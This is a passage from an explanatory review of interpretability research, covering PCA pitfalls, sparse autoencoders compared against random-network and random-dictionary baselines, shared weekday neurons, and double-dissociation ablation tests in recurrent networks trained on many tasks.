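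A single random walk would put 76 per cent of its variance in two components. But 300 independent random walks in a large enough space would move in different directions, so the top two components would hold only about half a per cent of the pooled variance. The runs on different mazes must therefore have something in common. The network could be reusing a set of operations, or all the runs could start from similar states and drift in the same direction as they settle, in which case the two components would largely encode the step number. A few features of the mazes, such as their difficulty, may also account for most of the differences between runs. Subtracting the average state at each step, and then the average state of each maze, would show how much variance the two components explain beyond these effects.

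The high cosine is also ambiguous, because it could come from a large constant vector that every state contains. If that vector is about 14 times as long as the part that varies, two otherwise unrelated states will have a cosine of 0.995. Transformers have large constant values in a few coordinates, and an agent's text adds more because the same instructions and output format recur at every step.

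Some of the experiments above show how strongly repeated text affects activations. When Mehta and Datta inserted neutral filler at the third step, the similarity between runs at the fourth rose from 0.922 to 0.979, although the runs did not become more consistent. An instruction to commit to a strategy raised the similarity to 0.995. It also reduced the variation in run length by 28 per cent relative to the filler, but the reduction relative to the ordinary agent was not statistically reliable. Subtracting the average activation does not remove the effect of text that appears at only some steps, such as the heading of a tool call, and that text can produce a large component of its own.

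Context also grows during a run, so later tokens have more text to attend to, and tool outputs make up a larger share of that text. This creates a trend over the run. Any quantity that rises or falls during the run will therefore correlate with any activation that does the same, even if the two are unconnected.

An ablation can be misleading for similar reasons. In one language model, removing the leading principal components from the residual stream eliminated the state's tendency to stay similar from token to token, while removing 256 random directions barely affected it. The experiment confirms that the slow variation lies in few directions, but not that those directions maintain the model's memory. The leading components of any slowly changing signal are the slow ones, as in the random walk, and in a model with 4,096 coordinates, 256 random directions contain on average only 6 per cent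 of the variance of any signal. Showing that the leading directions have a function of their own would require a control of equal variance, as it would for the persona subspace.

### A test for agent runs

A stronger test would fit the principal components on some runs and measure how much variance they explain in runs of different tasks. Components that describe only individual runs would explain little of the new data. Researchers should also compare states at the same step number and with similar context lengths, after subtracting the average state for that step. This removes the common trend that may dominate the maze trajectories.

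Phase randomisation provides a baseline that accounts for smoothness. It decomposes each coordinate's path over a run into waves, shifts every wave by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. The new path is as smooth as the original and has the same variance. The shifts must differ between coordinates, because using the same shifts for all of them leaves the covariance matrix, and therefore PCA's explained variance, unchanged. With separate shifts, any remaining low-dimensional structure comes from smoothness, a few high-variance coordinates or the small number of steps. To show structure beyond these effects, real activations would have to be more concentrated than the baseline. The method treats the end of a run as if it joined the beginning, so it works best on long runs without a trend.

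The second baseline shifts the activations in time relative to the agent's behaviour. If a component seems to rise before each search, the researcher would shift its values by ten or twenty steps, wrapping the end around to the start, and measure the association again. Both series stay as smooth as before, but they no longer line up. A real association should be clearly stronger at the true alignment than at almost all of the shifted ones. This baseline does not test how many components there are.

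Passing these tests would show that the low-dimensional structure is real and related to behaviour. Showing modularity would still require ablating subspaces and scoring the agent separately on choosing a tool, filling in its arguments, using its output, and deciding when to stop. Modularity predicts a double dissociation, in which, for example, ablating one subspace impairs tool choice but not the use of outputs, and ablating another does the reverse. Ablating control subspaces with the same variance should not produce this pattern. The scores have to come from matched situations, because an agent that picks the wrong tool also receives the wrong output, and its later steps will fail even if the parts that handle them are intact. Restarting each subtask from a saved correct run would avoid this problem.

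None of the studies described here meets this standard. Sun and Kazakov come closest. They held out whole runs and compared their results with a baseline for position and an untrained network. However, they measured decodability rather than dimension, and their intervention did not change what the agent did. Gong and colleagues changed an agent's behavior in the middle of a run, but there they scored only a single decision, whether the next reply began with a tool call.

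## Sparse autoencoders on trained and untrained networks

The studies of agents mostly tested one direction at a time. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can extract tens of thousands of directions from a network's activations and check whether they fall into groups. In one language model, the directions for mathematics and code lie close together. But SAEs also give orderly results on untrained networks, so such a group could reflect the text or the method rather than anything the network has learned.

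### More entries than coordinates

An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a short list of ingredients. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ with $d$ coordinates into a code $z$ of $m$ numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

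In the simplest version, $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, or one entry of the dictionary, and $z_j$ is the amount of entry $j$ in the activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most numbers in the code to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Instead of using a penalty, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest numbers in the code.

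PCA returns at most $d$ directions, all perpendicular, and generally needs all of them to rebuild an activation exactly. An SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the activation has coordinates. The entries can be at any angle, and the SAE uses only a few of them for each activation. An SAE would therefore suit a network that represents more concepts than its activations have coordinates, a situation researchers call superposition. Suppose activations have two coordinates and each input uses one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. If the three are equally common and equally strong, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions. An SAE with three entries can recover all three directions, because each activation then needs only one entry.

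The entries can't all be linearly independent when they outnumber the coordinates. They can still form groups, either by being active on the same inputs or by pointing in similar directions.

Sparsity also changes the meaning of "low-dimensional". If an SAE uses 41 entries for one activation, the reconstruction lies in a subspace of at most 41 dimensions (apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$). The reconstruction of the next activation may lie in a different subspace, and together these subspaces may span the whole space. The analyst controls the number of active entries through the penalty or the limit, so a small number is not a finding about the network.

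### The lobe for mathematics and code

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) first claimed that these dictionaries are modular. They looked for groups of entries in an SAE with about 16,000 entries, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They called these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. The entries in a lobe tend to be active in the same passages. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and cut them into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two entries as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block.

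Common entries co-occur often by chance, so the researchers needed a measure that corrects for frequency. The one that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of blocks in which entry $i$ is active, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which entries $i$ and $j$ are both active. If two entries are each active in 10 per cent of blocks and are active together in 1 per cent, $\phi$ is zero. If they are active together in 5 per cent, $\phi$ is 0.44. A clustering algorithm then divided the entries into a chosen number of lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into a lobe for dialogue and short messages and a lobe for scientific papers.

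So far the lobes depend only on when entries are active. Li and colleagues then compared them with the entries' decoder directions. They first clustered the entries again by the cosine similarity of these directions and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled cluster labels. They also trained a classifier to predict an entry's lobe from its direction and tested it on held-out entries. It exceeded a baseline with random directions by 74 standard deviations.

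Those numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the effect. With 16,000 entries, even a correlation of 0.1 would be more than 12 standard deviations from zero. Both baselines also destroy every link between direction and co-occurrence, whatever its cause. Words that appear in the same documents may already have similar vectors when they enter the network. Li and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which would be a better baseline. They acknowledge that they have not explained why the structure forms. They also did not remove a lobe to test whether the model would lose its ability to write code but still write prose.

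The dictionary is not low-dimensional either. The variances of its directions along successive principal components fall as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 in early and late layers. If the 100 largest variances followed the steeper law exactly, their participation ratio would be about 70, compared with 100 if they were equal. A set of directions can therefore spread over many dimensions and still contain a group of related directions.

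### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the missing kind of baseline on the usual quality scores for SAEs, though not on lobes. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each model:

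- In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the weight matrix it came from.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network.
- A third was the model as its developers had initialised it, before any training.
- As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so that the same word never entered the network in the same form twice.

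To score interpretability, a language model read passages in which an entry was active and described what they had in common. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the entry. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In many settings, the randomised networks' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained network's than to the control's. But in the smallest models, the randomised versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones.

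A random network can pass on structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input vectors are sparse combinations of certain directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most of $z$ is zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The multiplication changes the directions but not the sparse code $z$, so an SAE can still find that code. Text already has a sparse code, since each position contains one of tens of thousands of tokens. A randomised network still gives each token a fairly consistent vector, and an SAE can assign an entry to it. The control removes that consistency, which would explain why its scores drop sharply.

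Random networks may also make data look sparse when it isn't. When Heap and colleagues passed toy data through a small random network, an SAE could describe the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when they had a real sparse code. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The same reasoning applies to lobes. A large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors. With 2,304 coordinates, as in Gemma 2 2B, two perpendicular vectors typically end up with a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. If programming words have similar embeddings, their vectors would stay similar after a random layer of this kind. Attention could add to the effect even if the embeddings were random. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text adds an average of that text to every token, so tokens in code would come to share a component, much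 as neighbouring words did in the grid experiment. Nobody has shown that these effects account for the lobes in Gemma, but the published baselines don't rule it out.

### Dictionaries with random parts

An experimenter can also leave the network unchanged and randomise the SAE. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the two baselines test different things in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A random network shows whether a score depends on what the network learned, while a random dictionary shows whether it depends on what the SAE learned.

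Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose underlying directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones. When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, explained variance rose to about 71 per cent, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

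A rough calculation shows that a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data even if its directions are wrong. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given vector, so using it removes about 12 per cent of the vector's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, for 20 directions in all, would remove about 91 per cent. An encoder that picks all its entries in one step would remove less.

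TopK's success in the easy setting also depended on knowing the right number of active entries, which nobody knows for a language model. In a different synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when the limit on active entries rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations. The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had fixed random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each entry. The third, called "soft-frozen", could train its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

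| SAE | Explained variance | Description accuracy | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

*Scores from Korznikov and colleagues for one type of SAE (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active entries. A dash means that the paper gives no average.*

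Description accuracy measures how well a language model can use a written description of an entry to predict whether a passage activates it. Probing measures how well the best single entry detects a concept such as sentiment or a person's profession. Chance is 0.5 for both. In the editing test, the experimenters transfer part of the code for one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at keeping the others unchanged.

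Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this depends on choosing the best baseline for each task. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, and no single baseline matches the trained SAEs throughout. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing test also provides little evidence at two of the three layers, where the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it leaves every other fact intact.

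The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. Even so, when the researchers raised the threshold to 0.95, which lowers the maximum cosine to 0.31, the SAE scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

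The fully frozen versions provide cleaner evidence, and their probing scores are surprisingly high. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high scores to the size of the dictionary, because among 73,728 entries a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A well-labelled entry is therefore weak evidence that the network has a part for that concept. In Li and colleagues' dictionary, purely random directions did not predict an entry's lobe, which is some evidence that training moved the entries away from random directions.

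### Measures that detect training

Trained and random networks do differ on other measures. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the entry's activation in the passages that activate it most. An entry that responds only to the word "bank" has an entropy of zero. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, so most of their describable entries probably just tracked particular tokens. High entropy alone proves little, because the control with inconsistent embeddings had high entropy too.

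A measure of the connections between entries is more relevant to modularity. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of a feed-forward step and another on its output. They computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. With 32 active entries on each side, at most 1,024 numbers in the table can be nonzero for a given token. The researchers penalised the size of these numbers during training to favour dictionaries in which each output entry depends on few input entries.

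The penalty alone would make any network look sparsely connected, so Farnik and colleagues applied the same method to randomised transformers. The trained transformers reached much greater sparsity than the randomised ones, with little loss in reconstruction. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and the largest model in their main experiments has 410 million parameters. The finding is still better evidence of learned organisation than an interpretability score, because it concerns what the network computes and includes a baseline with the same penalty.

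However, connections can be sparse without forming modules, which would appear as blocks with many connections inside each block and few between them. If 1,000 entries sit on a ring and each depends only on its two neighbours, the table is almost empty, but no part of the ring is separate from the rest.

Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons in which training made a clear difference, one on single-layer language models and one on chess-playing models. They suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the input, so a random network has no sparse code in its input to preserve.

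### Shared neurons for the days of the week

Another approach is to decompose the activations of neurons inside the feed-forward step. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) did this with semi-NMF, which is related to the method that movement scientists apply to muscle recordings. Here neurons take the place of muscles, and tokens take the place of moments in time. Semi-NMF requires only the amounts of each pattern to be non-negative, so the patterns themselves can have negative values. They also set all but the largest values in each pattern to zero, so that each pattern involves a limited group of neurons. They used 100 to 400 patterns, far fewer than the entries of a typical SAE.

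To test steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified one pattern at a time while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B continued the words "I think that". Another language model scored how strongly each continuation expressed the pattern's concept and how fluent it was. The patterns outperformed SAE entries at every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples. The researchers kept the best of many settings for each pattern, and did the same for the other methods. The SAEs trained on the same small dataset may have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers expect more tuning would improve them.

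The patterns for the seven days shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday had more in common with each other than with the weekdays. The researchers then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the score (the logit) that the model gives each day as the next word.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Range of changes for the other days |
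|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

*Results from Shafran and colleagues.*

Amplifying the shared core raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. The core therefore appears to promote days of the week in general, while the smaller groups select a particular day.

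Some overlap would occur without training. Suppose each neuron computes a random weighted sum of its inputs and is active when the sum is positive. If two words have input vectors with a cosine of $\rho$, a neuron that is active for one of them is also active for the other with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

In a random layer, this overlap is 50 per cent for unrelated words and about 70 per cent for words with a cosine similarity of 0.6, so similar words would share neurons even without training. But those neurons would also have random effects on the output, so amplifying the shared ones would not be expected to make all seven weekdays more likely. The intervention is therefore much stronger evidence of learned organisation than the overlap.

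Shafran and colleagues also applied semi-NMF repeatedly, with fewer patterns each time. Patterns for single days merged into patterns for parts of the week, and then into patterns for days in general. Part of this hierarchy comes from the procedure, which has to merge something at each round, but it doesn't have to merge patterns in a way that makes sense. The solution can also depend on random starting values, and the researchers did not compare different ways of choosing them.

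Each group of neurons in the table favours its own day, which resembles a dissociation among seven functions. But amplifying neurons shows what effects they can have, not which of the model's functions depend on them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously dormant pathway. The weekday experiment also measured only the names of days, so the core neurons might promote months or other words too. Showing that they form a module would require a double dissociation, for example between weekdays and months.

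## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

In a recurrent network, the activity of the units at each moment depends on their activity a moment earlier. Recurrent networks with a few hundred units are well suited to the full test for modules, because a researcher can ablate any part of one and then score the network on every task it has learned. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Shreya Saha, Benjamin Bergen and Meenakshi Khosla, reports double dissociations in networks of this kind whose individual units are not specialised.

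### Specialised and mixed units

The design dates from 2019, when a group of neuroscientists trained single networks on 20 tasks borrowed mostly from animal experiments. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 such tasks. Apart from noise, the activity $h_t$ of the units follows

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,f(R\,h_{t-1} + S\,u_{t-1} + b)$$

so each step replaces a fifth of the old state. The table $R$ contains the strengths of the connections between units, $S$ those of the connections from the input $u$, and $b$ is a constant for each unit. The input contains a signal to wait or respond, stimuli that represent directions on a circle, and a rule input that specifies the task. In the task Anti, the correct response is the direction opposite to the stimulus. In DM1, a decision-making task, two stimuli appear and the correct response is the direction of the stronger one.

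The activation function $f$ turned out to matter a great deal. Softplus, $f(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$, is always positive and has no upper limit. Tanh takes values between −1 and 1. To compare how units take part in two tasks, the neuroscientists introduced the fractional task variance. For unit $i$ and tasks $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\text{FTV}_i = \frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i) - \text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i) + \text{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

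where $\text{Var}_A(h_i)$ is the variance of the unit's activity over trials of task $A$. The value is 1 for a unit that varies only in task $A$, −1 for one that varies only in task $B$, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues call a unit specialised if the value is beyond 0.5 in either direction, which means that one variance is more than three times the other. For Anti and DM1, 74 per cent of units were specialised in softplus networks but only 30 per cent in tanh networks.

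The original experiments had shown the same contrast over all 20 tasks. Most softplus networks formed more than five clusters of units, each active in its own subset of tasks, while most tanh networks formed only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed. Silencing one softplus cluster mainly impaired the Anti task and its variants.

Fractional task variance measures only selectivity, so researchers combine it with lesions. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) silenced shared and specialised clusters in a network trained on five choice tasks. It separately measured the share of trials the network completed and its accuracy on those trials, which distinguishes a network that no longer answers from one that answers wrongly.

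A network without clusters can still have low-dimensional activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied tanh networks in which the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is a random number plus $m_i n_j / N$, where $N$ is the number of units. Without external input, the average input to unit $i$ settles at

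$$\mu_i = \kappa m_i, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j [\phi_j]$$

where $[\phi_j]$ is the average activity of unit $j$. A single number, $\kappa$, therefore sets the average input to every unit, and an external input adds one more dimension. Individual units still respond in very different ways, because each has its own $m_i$ and its own random connections. The low dimension comes from the form of the connections and requires no groups of specialised units.

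### Shared dynamical motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined what the clusters compute. They trained networks on 15 tasks and located the fixed points, the states in which a network stays while its input is constant. A ring of fixed points can store a direction because the activity stays near the point on the ring where the stimulus left it. Driscoll and colleagues call such arrangements, and the activity around them, dynamical motifs.

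To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues blended the tasks' inputs in steps of 5 per cent and found the fixed points for each blend. In two memory tasks, one requiring a response towards the remembered stimulus and the other a response away from it, the fixed points of one task moved smoothly into those of the other, so both tasks used the same ring of fixed points. Two other tasks, which required the network to remember a category, shared a pair of fixed points. But when they blended a delayed Anti task with a task requiring an immediate response towards the stimulus, the relevant fixed point jumped. They acknowledge that a different way of blending the inputs might have revealed a link.

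Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so limited size alone doesn't explain the sharing. In a softplus network, silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In the two memory tasks, this lesion distorted the fixed points during the response but not during the stimulus. The clusters therefore correspond to steps that several tasks share, much as the games on the microprocessor shared its circuits.

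Tanh networks seem to have similar groupings in directions that mix many units. Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit varied in each period of each task, and correlated these patterns between periods. The correlations were similar in softplus and tanh networks, and trained networks resembled one another more than they resembled untrained ones. The comparison with untrained networks is a useful baseline for the effect of the inputs and the architecture, but it does not test whether the tanh groupings have separate functions.

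Driscoll and colleagues also propose a reason for the difference between the activation functions. A network performs best if computations that could interfere occupy perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular if

$$\sum_i x_i y_i = 0$$

If activity can't be negative, no term in the dot product of two activity patterns is negative, so the patterns are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Patterns with negative values can be perpendicular even if every unit is active in both, as with $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Softplus is never exactly zero, so the argument holds only approximately for it.

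Positivity may be only part of the explanation. In the 2019 experiments, networks with a rectified tanh, which ranges from 0 to 1, usually formed as few clusters as ordinary tanh networks. The neuroscientists instead emphasised that softplus has no upper limit. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025), however, the activity of networks with sigmoid units, which also range from 0 to 1, followed paths like those of networks with unbounded positive units and unlike those of tanh networks.

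### Permutations, rotations and invertible maps

If a tanh network has modules that mix many units, an experimenter has to find the right directions before ablating them. Saha and colleagues multiply the activity by a square matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Block $z_A$ should contain what function $A$ needs, $z_B$ what function $B$ needs, and the residual $z_{\text{res}}$ everything else. To ablate function $A$, they set $z_A$ to zero at every time step, convert the result back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue. They define three levels of modularity by the kind of matrix that is sufficient:

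- **Unit-level modularity:** $Q$ is a permutation, which only reorders the units. Each function has its own units.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** $Q$ is a rotation, which mixes units but preserves all lengths and angles. Each function has its own subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular.
- **Linear modularity:** $Q$ is any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the most that the matrix stretches any vector divided by the least. The subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.

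Each level includes the one before it. Two neurons with values $a+b$ and $b$ illustrate the third level. Signal $a$ lies along $(1,0)$ and signal $b$ along $(1,1)$. These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each signal its own axis. But subtracting the second neuron from the first gives $a$, and the second neuron alone gives $b$. This map is invertible, and setting its first output to zero erases $a$ from both neurons and leaves $b$ intact.

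The limit on the condition number matters because an invertible map can make any two non-parallel directions orthogonal. For two directions at an angle $\theta$, this requires a condition number of at least $\cot(\theta/2)$, which is 2.4 for 45 degrees and 11.4 for 10 degrees. Ablation also disturbs the activity more at small angles. If two large signals nearly cancel, removing one leaves the other, and the activity can grow by a factor of up to $1/\sin\theta$, or 5.8 at 10 degrees.

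### Training the map and scoring the ablation

For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f_A(z_A), y^A) + L_{\text{task}}(f_B(z_B), y^B) + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs for the two tasks, and the last term keeps $Q$ within the chosen level. The loss is low if each block contains enough information to perform its task, even if the network does not rely on that information. The ablation separately tests whether it does.

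The double-dissociation index summarises the result:

$$\text{DDI} = \max(s - c,\ 0)$$

Each of the two ablations has an intended effect, the loss of accuracy on the task it targets, and a side effect, the loss on the other task. $s$ is the smaller of the two intended effects and $c$ is the larger of the two side effects, so one strong ablation cannot compensate for a weak or unselective one. A score of zero means that the larger side effect was at least as large as the smaller intended effect, which can happen even when both ablations reduce accuracy.

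In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a context signal indicated which one to report.

| Ablation | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

*Averages over ten networks, from Saha and colleagues.*

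The average intended effects are 0.364 and 0.314, and the average side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. Subtracting the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect gives an index of $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$. The scale ends at 1, but a network that lost one function completely would still guess correctly between two answers half the time, so its accuracy would drop by only 0.372. The index is therefore about three-quarters of the practical maximum.

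Only the invertible maps separated motion from colour. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero at every subspace size tested. With invertible maps, the index rose until each subspace had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions, then levelled off. Saha and colleagues thus measured the dimension of a function in these networks by its effect on behaviour rather than its share of the variance.

By contrast, a regression on the same networks found two almost perpendicular axes, one that predicted the motion evidence ($R^2 = 0.77$) and one that predicted the colour evidence ($R^2 = 0.76$). Removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks hardly depended on either one, which the regression alone would not have shown.

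### Scores for Anti and DM1

The networks trained on 11 tasks gave the following scores for Anti and DM1.

| Method | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

*Double-dissociation index, from Saha and colleagues.*

Choosing units by their fractional task variance is nearly enough in softplus networks but fails completely in tanh networks, where a rotation recovers a clear double dissociation. The comparison slightly favors the rotation, because it was trained while the unit ranking came from a formula. A trained permutation, which is a fairer comparison, scored 0.08 in tanh networks, still far below the rotation.

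The exact values are less reliable than the contrast. During training, the researchers saved $Q$ every 100 rounds and kept the copy that produced the largest selective losses of accuracy, as measured by a rough version of the index. This choice favoured maps that dissociate the tasks, even though the final test used 500 new trials per task. The scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for invertible maps also equal the highest across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits tested. The small fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in softplus networks is probably noise, since each accuracy, measured on 500 trials, has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points.

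Tanh networks therefore have separable subspaces for at least one pair of tasks, as Driscoll and colleagues had suggested. The 2019 paper had also anticipated this possibility, noting that linearly mixing the units of a clustered network would hide the clusters but preserve how the network builds tasks from common parts.

### Could the map create the separation?

Because the researchers train $Q$ on the correct answers, a flexible enough map might produce a dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks. For each trained map, they made 100 random maps that stretched activity by the same factors but in random directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers.

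| Map | Double-dissociation index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

*Averages over ten networks, from Saha and colleagues.*

Flexibility alone does not produce the result. The random maps also show that an arbitrary intervention with the same capacity for distortion is not selective. But Saha and colleagues report neither control for the networks trained on 11 tasks, which produced the best-known numbers. Shuffled answers are also a weak control. A block trained on them contains no particular information about the task, so there is no reason to expect that ablating it would harm one task more than the other.

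For the 11-task networks, the comparison used different pairs of tasks. DM1 has a delayed version, in which the network must remember the first stimulus until the second arrives, and a context-dependent version, in which it must ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the invertible maps scored at most 0.05 when DM1 was paired with either version in softplus networks, and almost exactly zero in tanh networks.

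These failures are reassuring, because a method that separated every pair would be useless. If the delayed version needs everything that DM1 needs plus a memory, any damage to DM1 also damages the delayed version. A double dissociation between the two is then impossible, even if the network has separate modules for comparing stimuli and remembering them. Testing the motifs of Driscoll and colleagues as functions, instead of whole tasks, would reveal such modules.

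The dissociation might also be an artefact of the rule input, which pushes the units in a fixed direction for each task. Ablating the Anti subspace might erase the signal that specifies Anti and leave the computation itself intact. The other pairs of tasks also have separate rule inputs but did not dissociate, which counts against this explanation. However, a network that lost the rule for DM1 might perform a similar task instead and still answer correctly. In the motion and colour networks, removing the axis that encodes the context barely affected accuracy. This is further evidence against the explanation, but it does not settle the question for Anti and DM1. Ablating only the direction of each rule input and comparing the damage could test it.

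### The residual

In the motion and colour networks, ablating the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points, less than half the drop each targeted ablation caused in its own task. A three-way split would be misleading if the networks relied mainly on the residual, but these results suggest they do not. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual contains or supports shared or redundant information. The networks therefore resemble two partly separate routes with common support rather than two independent circuits.

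The residual is also much larger than the other blocks. It has 226 dimensions if motion and colour have 15 each. Ablating it removes far more of the state, so the equal losses might reflect general damage to the network. Ablating random subspaces of the same size and variance would help distinguish such damage from the loss of a shared function.

### Retrieval from images and sentences

Saha and colleagues make similar claims about pretrained image and language models, but their evidence is different. They trained $Q$ on pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For images, they repainted each photograph in many artistic styles. One block was trained to place pictures of the same scene close together, and the other to do so for pictures in the same style. For sentences, one block grouped paraphrases, and the other grouped sentences with the same grammatical structure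 but different words.

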